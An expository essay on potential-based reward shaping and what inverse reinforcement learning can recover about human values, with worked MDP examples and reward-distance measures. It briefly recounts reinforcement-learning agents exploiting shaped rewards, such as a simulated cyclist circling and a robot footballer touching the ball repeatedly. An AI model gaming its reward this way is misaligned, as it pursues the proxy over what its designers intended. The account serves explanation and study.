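# Limits of potential-based reward shaping invariance when recovering human values

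## Background: reward functions, potential shaping and learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number attached to each step the agent takes, and an engineer usually has to choose it. In potential-based reward shaping, the engineer picks any function of the agent's situation, called the potential, and uses it to adjust these numbers. Each step's reward is increased by the potential of the situation where the step ends (scaled down a little for delay) minus the potential of the situation where it began. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this adjustment doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, whatever potential the engineer picks.

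Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. When the agent is a person, the aim is to learn something about what that person values. The shaping theorem limits this, because an observer who can only watch cannot distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour. At best, the observer recovers the person's reward up to a shaping term. Whether that matters depends on how the observer wants to use the recovered reward, and in particular on whether the person's surroundings, patience and way of choosing stay the same.

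### A walk to work

A person walks to work every morning. From home, a street leads to a café and a path leads into a park. From the park, a lane leads to the same café and a gate opens next to the office. The café leads only to the office, where the walk ends.

The standard model for a situation like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (here home, park, café and office), actions (the turnings the walker can take), a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for choosing the starting state. The transition function τ, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Every turning in this town leads where the map shows, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1, though roadworks will change that later. The reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to each transition from a state s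 to a next state s' by an action a. Suppose the walker gets 2 for entering the park, another 2 for taking the lane, 0 for taking the street, 6 for reaching the office by the gate and 8 for reaching it through the café.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Here γ = ½, which is absurdly impatient for a walk but keeps the arithmetic short. A trajectory is a run of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

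G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The walk through the park and down the lane has a return of 2 + ½·2 + ¼·8 = 5. The walk through the park and out by the gate has a return of 2 + ½·6 = 5. The walk along the street has a return of 0 + ½·8 = 4.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return. A walker who takes the path with probability p, and the street otherwise, has an expected return of 4 + p. The policy ordering ranks all policies by expected return, and the optimal policies are those with the highest expected return.

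It also helps to be able to judge a single choice. The optimal value V∗(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onward when every later choice is the best one. The optimal Q-value Q∗(s, a) is the same thing for someone who first takes action a, good or bad, and chooses well afterwards. The two satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the worth of a choice now to the worth of the choices after it:

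Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a')]

The expectation E is over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the actions a' available there. We can find the state values by working backwards from the office. The café has value 8. The park has value 6, since the lane gives 2 + ½·8 = 6 and the gate also gives 6. At home, the path gives 2 + ½·6 = 5 and the street gives 0 + ½·8 = 4, so home has value 5. The advantage function, A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), is the difference between an action's Q-value and the value of the state. It is zero for a best action and negative for any worse one. The street's advantage is 4 − 5 = −1.

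### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In loose terms, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an observer who sees a policy that arose from an unknown reward function, together with some transition function and discount factor. The observer must find a reward function as similar as possible to the true one. How much an error matters depends on the purpose. A wrong reward function is acceptable to an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate the agent, provided the imitation is good, but not to an observer who wants to know what the agent cares about.

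The observer has to assume some link between the reward and the behaviour of the demonstrator, the person or agent being observed. This assumed link is called the behavioural model. According to Skalse and Abate, most current IRL methods assume one of three such models.

The simplest is that the demonstrator is optimal, and so takes an action only if no other action beats it:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q∗(s, a) = max Q∗(s, a')

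Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally when they formally introduced the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in 2000. Under this assumption, the walker would always take the path and then either the lane or the gate. If the walker took the street on even one morning, that would refute the model. The model therefore fits people poorly, because they make mistakes.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and better ones more often:

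π(a | s) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ∗(s, a'))

The sum runs over all actions a' in that state, and the positive number β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours the better ones. The walker takes the path rather than the street on about 73% of mornings with β = 1, and about 95% with β = 3. Subtracting the same number from every Q-value in a state multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so only differences between Q-values matter, and replacing Q∗ with A∗ would give the same probabilities.

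The third model is maximum causal entropy (MCE). Its demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness:

E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))]

H is the entropy of the choice at each state. It is zero if the demonstrator is certain to take one action, and log 2, about 0.69, for a coin toss between two. The weight α sets how much the bonus counts. The policy that maximises this sum looks like the Boltzmann formula with 1/α in the place of β and with a "soft" Q-value in the place of Q∗. The soft version obeys its own Bellman equation:

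Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γα log Σ exp(Q_soft(s', a')/α)]

So the logarithm of a sum over all the next actions replaces the maximum. In the park, the lane and the gate are each worth 6. A Boltzmann-rational walker values the park at 6 whether it has one such exit or two. An MCE walker with α = 1 values it at log(2e⁶), about 6.69, because a second good exit lets the walker choose less carefully without losing reward. The path's soft value is then about 5.35 against the street's 4, and the walker takes the path on 79% of mornings. Skalse and Abate defend the idea with the example of a person with limited attention, who may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections because one failed connection would spoil the plan.

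None of these is a serious account of how people decide, and Skalse and Abate expect all three to be wrong in practice. But in all three, the reward influences behaviour only through long-run value, and the rest of this section relies on that shared feature.

### Why engineers add a potential

Shaping began as a way to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so engineers add small rewards along the way. But the robot may then keep collecting the small rewards instead of reaching the goal.

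Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short line of positions. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, the last move to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If every move towards the goal also gets a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. Each trip back and forth then gains 1, and repeating it eventually gives more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, adds the example of a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

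What these failures have in common is a loop that pays. Parr's lecture therefore arrives at the remedy by asking for extra rewards that sum to zero around any loop, at least when there is no discounting. Differences in height have this property, since a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as much as they have descended. Replace height with any function Φ of states, put in the discount factor, and the result is potential shaping:

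R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal adds 3 to the reward for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. Moving back and forth now gives a negative total reward. Klassen reports that the 1999 experiments used a grid world where each step had a reward of -1 and a move succeeded with probability 0.8, with a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The distance divided by 0.8 is a rough estimate of the number of steps remaining. Ng and colleagues found that potentials based on distances and subgoals could cut learning time substantially.

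### The theorem and its proof

The first half of the theorem, sufficiency, is that adding a term of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), for some potential Φ, leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every transition function and every original reward. The second half, necessity, concerns terms that don't have this form. It needs more careful wording and is discussed below.

Sufficiency follows from adding up the shaping terms along a trajectory. Over the first n steps they contribute

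[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. Everything in the middle cancels in this way, as when the segments of a telescope slide into one another, and two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

For an infinite trajectory, the first of these terms goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. For a trajectory that ends in a terminal state, the first term is zero if Φ is zero there. In both cases, the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). This difference is the same for every trajectory from s₀, whatever the agent does, so the best policies remain the best.

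We can check this in the walker's town with arbitrary potentials, say Φ(home) = 3, Φ(park) = 10, Φ(café) = −2 and Φ(office) = 0.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to park, by the path | 2 | ½·10 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| Home to café, by the street | 0 | ½·(−2) − 3 = −4 | −4 |
| Park to café, by the lane | 2 | ½·(−2) − 10 = −11 | −9 |
| Park to office, by the gate | 6 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −4 |
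| Café to office | 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 10 |

The three-step walk from home through the park and the café had rewards 2, 2 and 8 and a return of 5. Its new rewards are 4, −9 and 10, and its new return is 4 − 4.5 + 2.5 = 2. The return of the walk out by the gate goes from 5 to 4 − 2 = 2, and that of the walk along the street goes from 4 to −4 + 5 = 1. Each return has fallen by 3, which is Φ(home). The individual rewards have changed much more unevenly, and the lane, which had a small positive reward, now has the lowest reward in town.

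In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) develop the analogy with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The work needed to move a weight through a gravitational field depends only on where the weight starts and ends. They define a discounted version of the gradient under which shaping terms correspond to such fields and returns correspond to the work done along a route.

### The rest of the ranking survives too

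The proof never asks whether a policy is any good. It shifts the return of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount, and therefore the expected return of every policy as well:

J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The expectation is over starting states, which the policy does not control. For a walker who takes the path with probability p, the expected return changes from 4 + p to 1 + p. Shaping therefore preserves the ordering of all policies and the differences between their expected returns. Klassen concludes that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original, which is reassuring because most learning algorithms stop short of the optimum.

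The same holds one state at a time. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, and inside the expectation add γΦ(s') and take it away again:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q∗ − Φ in place of Q∗. The equation has only one solution, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the Q-value and the value of the state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) states these shifts for the values of any policy, optimal or not. It then shows that the difference between Q and V, the advantage function, is unchanged because both shift by the same amount. At home the path was worth 5 and the street 4; now they are worth 2 and 1, and the street's advantage is still −1.

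All three behavioural models therefore give the same behaviour before and after shaping. An optimal demonstrator picks actions with zero advantage, and shaping doesn't change which actions those are. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's probabilities depend only on advantages, so the walker still takes the path on 73% of mornings. The entropy bonus in an MCE demonstrator's objective depends on the policy, not the reward, so shaping lowers the whole objective by a constant and the same policy maximises it. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping also lowers the soft Q-value by Φ(s). In the example, the path's soft Q-value falls from 5.35 to 2.35 and the street's from 4 to 1, and the walker still takes the path on 79% of mornings.

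### What necessity does and does not say

The 1999 theorem also shows that potential shaping is the only additive term with this guarantee. According to the restatement in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, if an added term is not potential-based, then there are a transition function and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. Such a term may still leave the optimal policy unchanged in a particular MDP.

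In the town example, subtracting 1 from the street's reward and changing nothing else adds a term that no potential can produce. The transitions into the office require Φ to be zero at the café and in the park, so the path requires Φ(home) = 0 while the street requires Φ(home) = 1. The optimal walks nevertheless stay the same, and the path's lead over the street grows from 1 to 2. In a second town, where the street's reward starts at 1.5, the street is the best route, worth 5.5 against the path's 5. Subtracting 1 from the street's reward there makes the walk through the park optimal. The same term therefore changes the best walk in the second town but not in the first.

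Even in the first town, the change leaves behaviour the same only if the walker is optimal. The street's advantage falls from −1 to −2, so a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 takes the street on 12% of mornings instead of 27%. An observer of a noisy demonstrator could therefore detect a change that does not affect the optimal policy, which is one reason the behavioural model matters so much to what IRL can recover.

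The original necessity result applies to an engineer who knows nothing about the dynamics, so that any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues point out that engineers usually know more. In a grid world, they may be unsure where the walls are but quite sure that the agent can't jump from one corner to the other. They prove that bounded potential shaping is still the only safe additive term under such partial knowledge, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, two different actions could lead to them. Some MDP consistent with the engineer's knowledge then lets the agent control which successor it reaches. A term that preserves optimal policies in every MDP consistent with that knowledge is therefore a potential term, and so also preserves the entire policy ordering.

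Reward terms that are not potential-based are common in practice. Many engineers add "intrinsic motivation" bonuses to help an agent explore when rewards are rare. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that these bonuses often change the set of optimal policies by accident.

### What the proof holds fixed

The cancellation works only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor γ as the return. Each bracket adds a potential that the next bracket subtracts, so if the two discount factors differ, a remainder is left at every step. Parr remarks that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping term. If they still discount the return, the proof no longer applies. An observer makes the equivalent mistake by inferring a reward from someone with one discount factor and then using that reward with another.

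Shaping can also change which policy is optimal when terminal states have different potentials. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, each one step from a state with potential 0. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. With shaping, the first returns 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first for any γ above 10/99. This happens because shaping leaves a term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return, which depends on where the agent ends up and how soon.

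Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition, but in the 2017 paper he explains that this fails because the same difference in potentials can occur one step earlier. He instead sets the potential to zero in whichever state a trajectory stops, even if it stops only because the engineer limited the number of steps. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. Skalse and colleagues define potential functions to be zero at every terminal state.

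Trajectories that never end pose a smaller problem, which is that the leftover term has to go to zero. It always does when γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, but it may not when there are infinitely many. Jenner and colleagues consider two infinite paths leading from one starting state. Any reward on those paths can be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some Φ, including a reward that makes one path better than the other. But Φ may have to grow without limit, fast enough to offset the discounting, so they require bounded potentials. When γ = 1, the 1999 theorem, as Klassen describes it, requires an absorbing state that every policy is certain to reach.

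The conclusion about behaviour, unlike the one about returns, also assumes that the demonstrator responds to long-run value. At home, a walker who considered only the next reward would compare 2 with 0 under the original rewards, and 4 with −4 under the shaped ones. Some other potentials would reverse the comparison, so a planner with this limitation can behave differently under two rewards that are equivalent under the theorem.

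The dynamics need not stay fixed, because the transition function does not appear in the telescoping sum. The cancellation happens on each trajectory separately, and the dynamics only affect how likely each trajectory is. Suppose roadworks divert the walker from the street into the park on half of all mornings, and the diversion has a reward of 0. The street's worth drops to ½·4 + ½·3 = 3.5. Under the shaped reward, the two outcomes are worth −4 + ½·10 = 1 and 2 + ½·(−4) = 0, which average 0.5. The difference is again 3, and the path's lead over the street grows from 1 to 1.5 under both rewards. So shaping over full transitions (s, a, s') preserves the optimal policies, and the whole ordering of policies, under every transition function. The invariance can fail if someone first averages the shaped reward over next states into a single number for each state and action, because that number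 depends on the old transition probabilities.

### The same theorem from the observer's side

Shaping is safe for an engineer to add because it never changes the agent's choices. An observer who sees only those choices therefore cannot detect it.

The best potential an engineer could pick is the optimal value V∗. Klassen and Parr both note that if Φ equals V∗, the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero everywhere and is trivial to learn, because all the planning was already done in computing the reward. In the walker's town, the potentials are then 5 for home, 6 for the park, 8 for the café and 0 for the office. The shaped reward for the path is 2 + ½·6 − 5 = 0, and it is also 0 for the lane, the gate and the last stretch from the café. For the street it is 0 + ½·8 − 5 = −1.

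The two sets of rewards describe people with little in common. The first walker enjoys the park and wants to get to the office, preferably with coffee. The second is indifferent to the park, the coffee and the office, and mildly dislikes one street. Under any of the three behavioural models, they take the same walks equally often, both in this town and in the one with roadworks, provided that the shaping also covers the diversion. Watching these walks for longer would therefore not help an observer tell which walker was which. Home, park and café can each have any potential, so a three-dimensional family of rewards fits the walks equally well. Where transitions are uncertain, successor-state redistribution (moving reward between possible next states while keeping its average the same) adds more rewards that fit.

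## What demonstrations reveal when nothing changes

Suppose an observer has watched a demonstrator for an unlimited time, knows exactly how the demonstrator's reward produces behaviour, and will use the inferred reward only in the same environment, with the same discount factor. No real observer is in this position, but it shows what ambiguity would remain however much data the observer collected. Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards would still fit the behaviour. For two of the three standard behavioural models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants to plan or predict behaviour in that environment, but more serious for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about.

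### Ambiguity as a partition

We can model the demonstrator as a function f that turns a reward R into behaviour f(R). The observer sees f(R∗), where R∗ is the true reward, and looks for a reward that would produce the same behaviour. We put two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). These groups partition the set of possible rewards, and the partition describes the ambiguity of the data. With unlimited data, the observer can identify the group that contains R∗, but not which member is R∗. An IRL algorithm will still output one reward from the group, but which one depends on how the algorithm works, since every member fits the demonstrator's behaviour equally well.

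A use of the reward is a function too. Planning the best walk turns a reward into a policy, and asking how much the walker enjoys entering the park turns a reward into a number. A use g tolerates the ambiguity if it gives the same answer for every reward in a group:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Planning the best walk in the same town passes this test, but the question about the park fails it because the equivalent rewards in the previous section assigned 2, 4 and 0 to entering the park.

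If a quantity leaves the reward ambiguous, anything computed from that quantity does too. Q-values determine the reward only up to successor-state redistribution, and a Boltzmann-rational policy is a function of the Q-values. Two rewards with the same Q-values therefore give the same policy, so no algorithm that works from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behaviour can distinguish them.

### Successor-state redistribution

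Two rewards differ by successor-state redistribution if every action in every state has the same expected reward under both:

E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')]

The expectation is over the next state s', with the probabilities that the dynamics give it.

In the roadworks example, the street was equally likely to lead to the café or the park, with a reward of 0 either way. If the rewards are instead 6 for reaching the café and −6 for the diversion, their average is still 0. An open street is then worth 6 + ½·8 = 10 and a diversion −6 + ½·6 = −3. These average 3.5, which is what the street was worth before, so the walker takes it just as often.

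But these rewards describe different people. One doesn't mind whether the street is open or closed, and the other is delighted when it is open and furious when it is closed. The walker has to choose the street before finding out whether it is open, so only the average reward affects the choice. The same ambiguity applies to a person's feelings about anything they can't control, as long as the average stays the same.

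The outcomes need not be equally likely. If the roadworks closed the street on only one morning in four, adding 2 to the reward for the café would mean subtracting 6 from the reward for the diversion to keep the average unchanged, since ¾·2 − ¼·6 = 0. Transitions with probability zero don't count towards the average. A direct transition from home to the office could have a reward of a million without affecting anyone's behaviour, because no action in this town makes it possible.

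Unlike shaping, redistribution preserves every Q-value, but it can change which of two walks from the same start has the higher return. Redistribution also depends on the transition probabilities, whereas shaping over full transitions does not. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Earlier analyses of ambiguity made similar assumptions. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend only on the state, and Cao and colleagues (2021) considered rewards that depend on the state and action.

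### Noisy demonstrators fix the policy ordering

Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and successor-state redistribution. The same is true for maximum causal entropy (MCE) policies.

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, we can follow the inference step by step. The ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between their advantages:

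log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β(A∗(s, a) − A∗(s, b))

The most frequent action in a state is a best one, so its advantage is zero. The observer can learn the whole advantage function by comparing the frequencies of the other actions in each state with that of the most frequent one. For example, if the walker takes the path on 73% of mornings and the street on 27%, and β = 1, the street's advantage is log(0.27/0.73), or about −1.

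They still don't know the value of any state. Suppose they guess a value V(s) for each one, with zero for terminal states. The Bellman equation then tells them what the expected rewards must be:

E[R(s, a, s')] = A∗(s, a) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

Every guess V gives a reward under which the observed behaviour is Boltzmann-rational. Replacing V with V − Φ changes the reward by the shaping term for Φ, so choosing a guess amounts to choosing a potential. The equation determines only the average reward over next states, so the observer can also redistribute the reward among those states without changing that average.

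A policy leaves much of the reward function undetermined. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and no terminal states, a reward function consists of 10·4·10 = 400 numbers. A policy has only 3 independent probabilities in each state, or 30 in all. Of the 370 remaining dimensions, 360 come from redistributing reward across next states and 10 from potentials.

Even so, the observer can rank every policy under the demonstrator's reward after seeing only one. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Two rewards that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator cannot distinguish therefore always have the same policy ordering.

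The observer even learns the scale of the reward, but only because they know β. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour, so an observer who had to estimate both could not separate them. This ambiguity would not affect the policy ordering, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change it.

When the observer sees trajectories rather than the policy itself, the rewards in unreachable states are completely unconstrained, because trajectories don't show what the demonstrator would do there. Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators eventually visit every state they can reach, so for them this problem is limited to unreachable states.

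### Optimal demonstrators show less

A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than one who never does, because an optimal demonstrator shows only which actions are best, not how bad the others are.

If the walker can also take a bus from home to the office, and the path is worth 5, the street 4 and the bus 3, an optimal walker always takes the path. They would still do so if the bus were worth 4.5, even though always taking the bus would then rank above always taking the street. The choices of a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 would reveal the change. This walker takes the street on 24% of mornings and the bus on 9% when the bus is worth 3, but the street on 19% and the bus on 31% when it is worth 4.5.

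The exact result is that knowing all the optimal actions in every state determines the reward up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. To make one, choose a new value ψ(s) for each state, then choose any new reward R₂ that satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and strict inequality for the rest. The old best actions then reach the new values exactly, and every other action falls short by as much or as little as we like. Shaping and redistribution are special cases in which the shortfalls stay the same.

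Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, some pairs of rewards have the same optimal policies but different policy orderings. This doesn't happen for every reward. In the original town, without the bus, the street is the only suboptimal action, so a policy is better the less often it takes the street, however bad the street is.

All this assumes that the optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Suppose a walker always leaves the park by the lane and never by the gate. If we know that they use all their best options, the gate must be worse. Without that assumption, they might have settled on one of two equally good exits, and we can't tell whether the gate is worse. We then may not recover the full set of optimal policies. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is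 compatible with any behavior.

Trajectories from an optimal demonstrator also leave out more than those from a noisy one, because an optimal demonstrator may never visit parts of the environment that are easy to reach. If the gate's reward is 7 instead of 6, still without the bus or the roadworks, an optimal walker never visits the café. The last stretch from the café to the office could then have a reward of 1,000 without changing the walker's trajectories, as long as going to the café remained unattractive. For that, the lane would need a reward below −493 and the street one below −494.5.

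### Continuous states and actions

These results concern finite sets of states and actions, such as a town with four places, and don't cover continuous quantities, such as a car's speed. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extended the analysis of entropy-regularised demonstrators, the kind MCE describes, to a very general class of state and action spaces that includes continuous ones. Their setting has a fixed number of steps and a reward that depends on the state, the action and the time. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes on events of probability zero. The shaping term uses the expected potential of the next state, and there is no redistribution because the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

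One reward in the group is α log π(a | s), where π is the demonstrator's policy and α is the weight on the entropy bonus. It explains the policy perfectly. The MCE walker with α = 1 takes the path on 79% of mornings, so this reward gives −0.23 for the path and −1.58 for the street. It gives −0.69 for both the lane and the gate, each of which the walker chooses half the time. Every state has a soft value of zero, so the walker never needs to look ahead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic. A person with a lifelong plan would produce the same demonstrations as a person who just likes doing, at each moment, what the first person does.

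The same paper also shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This error excludes differences in the weights that don't affect behaviour, so more demonstrations improve the estimate only for the part of the reward that behaviour can identify.

### Valuing money and valuing what it buys

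In one example, a person works for money and then buys something they want. They begin with no money, and at each step they can work or rest. Once they have the money, they can spend it or wait. The purchase gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. A second version of the example adds shaping with Φ(money) = 10 and a potential of zero elsewhere.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
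|---|---|---|---|
| No money to money, by working | 0 | 0.9·10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| No money to no money, by resting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Money to purchase, by spending | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Money to money, by waiting | 0 | 0.9·10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

Under the original reward, obtaining the money is worth nothing in itself and the purchase is worth 10. Under the new one, obtaining the money is worth 9 and the purchase nothing. Working and then spending has a return of 0 + 0.9·10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9·0 = 9 under the new one. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses to work rather than rest 71% of the time, and to spend rather than wait 73% of the time, under either reward.

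This person's behaviour shows that they will usually work to get money that they can spend in this way. It doesn't show whether they value the money itself or only the purchase, because it fits both rewards, which differ in whether the good part comes on payday or in the shop. An observer who runs an IRL algorithm and finds a reward of 9 for obtaining money therefore can't conclude that the person values money.

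The two rewards still predict the same behaviour when the shop is closed, because shaping over full transitions works under any dynamics. The new reward gives 9 for working, which might suggest that the person would go on working for the money itself, but it also subtracts 1 for every later step that the person holds on to the money. With the shop closed, those subtractions never end, so the discounted total from working is 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 0. Working also brings 0 under the original reward.

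A different person might simply like being paid, with a reward of 9 for obtaining the money and 0 for everything else, including waiting. They would keep working after the shop closed, but the observer could identify them while it was still open. They have no reason to prefer spending to waiting, so if they were Boltzmann-rational they would spend on only 50% of occasions instead of 73%. Demonstrations can therefore rule out some versions of "this person values money", but not the one in which the penalty for waiting exactly offsets the pleasure of being paid.

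We also can't learn the size of any single reward from behaviour, because we can give a transition any reward we like by choosing the potential of the state where it starts. In an environment that never ends, we can even add the same amount to every reward. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 0.9·(−50) + 50 = 5 to each one. Someone who gets −2 at every step and someone who gets 3 at every step behave alike, so we can't tell from behaviour whether a person's life is going well.

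Failing to recover the potential seems to lose nothing real if a person's values are just their ranking of the available ways to act. Economists can add a constant to a utility function without changing anyone's preferences, and perhaps adding a potential is similar. This is less convincing if we also want to know which events are good for the person and which only lead to good events. Although Skalse and Abate are mainly interested in understanding motivations, they call the ambiguity of Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators unproblematic in a fixed environment because it preserves the policy ordering. That is a good standard for planning, but it doesn't distinguish the payday story from the shop story.

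### How far apart two rewards are

Sorting rewards into groups shows whether two rewards are equivalent, but not whether a wrong one is nearly right. Comparing their values directly would be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly without changing how it orders policies, and negating a reward whose values are all close to zero reverses the ordering even though the values barely change.

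The STARC distance (short for Standardised Reward Comparison) first removes shaping and redistribution, then removes differences of scale, and finally measures how far apart the rewards are.

For the removal step, Skalse and Abate give a simple method. Pick any policy π as a reference, work out the value V^π(s) of following it from each state, and replace the reward by

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s') − V^π(s)]

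The expectation is again over next states, so the result doesn't depend on which one occurs. It measures how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. With "work, then spend" as the reference policy in the money example, the original and shaped rewards both become 0 for working, −0.9 for resting, 0 for spending and −1 for waiting. The reward of the person who simply likes being paid becomes 0, −0.9, 0 and 0.

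The next step divides each list of numbers by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and leaves a list of zeros unchanged. The original reward then has −0.67 for resting and −0.74 for waiting, and the payday lover's has −1 and 0. The last step takes half the straight-line distance between the lists, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 between the original and shaped rewards, and about 0.41 between the original and the payday lover's. Other versions of the removal step, the measure of length or the final distance would give different figures, but all STARC distances agree up to constant factors.

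What makes the distance useful is its connection to regret, the return that someone loses by the true reward R₁ when they rely on another reward R₂. Suppose R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then the loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ has an upper limit:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

J₁ is the expected return under R₁, d is the distance, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. A lower limit of the same form holds with a smaller constant L. For any two rewards, some such switch loses at least L times the range of returns times the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. A distance of zero means the two rewards have the same policy ordering.

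The constants still matter, because a distance of 0.41 can allow a loss of more than 41%. The payday lover's reward rates working and then waiting forever as highly as working and then spending. Someone who wanted the purchase but worked and then waited forever would get 0 instead of 9. That loss is the whole range between the best and worst policies in this environment, so U must be at least 1/0.41, or about 2.4.

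We can also use a distance between rewards to measure the size of a group of indistinguishable rewards, taking the largest distance between any two members. This largest distance is always 0 for Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators. For optimal demonstrators it is 0 for some groups and positive for others, again leaving aside environments with one state and two actions. Skalse and Abate didn't calculate the largest value, but they expect it to be quite large in most cases.

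Two earlier measures address the same problem. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) introduced EPIC (Equivalent Policy Invariant Comparison) and proved that it limits the regret of optimal policies, even when the environment's dynamics change. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so it can't remove redistribution, because what counts as redistribution depends on the transition probabilities. Wulfe et al. (2022) proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses some information about the dynamics, but they did not prove a limit on regret.

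*STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret in the sense used above. This is consistent with the result of Gleave et al., which concerns optimal policies, because the STARC definition considers any two policies and measures the loss against the full range of returns. In the *STARC* experiments, STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC or DARD. But a STARC distance is defined for one transition function and one discount factor, so two rewards at distance 0 in one environment may be far apart in another.

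## When the environment's dynamics change

People often infer a reward in one environment and want to use it in another. Skalse and colleagues give the example of learning in a simulation whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world. A city planner might infer what commuters want from their current routes, then use that to predict what they will do once a road closes. In both cases, the demonstrator's reward stays the same while the transition function changes from τ₁ to τ₂.

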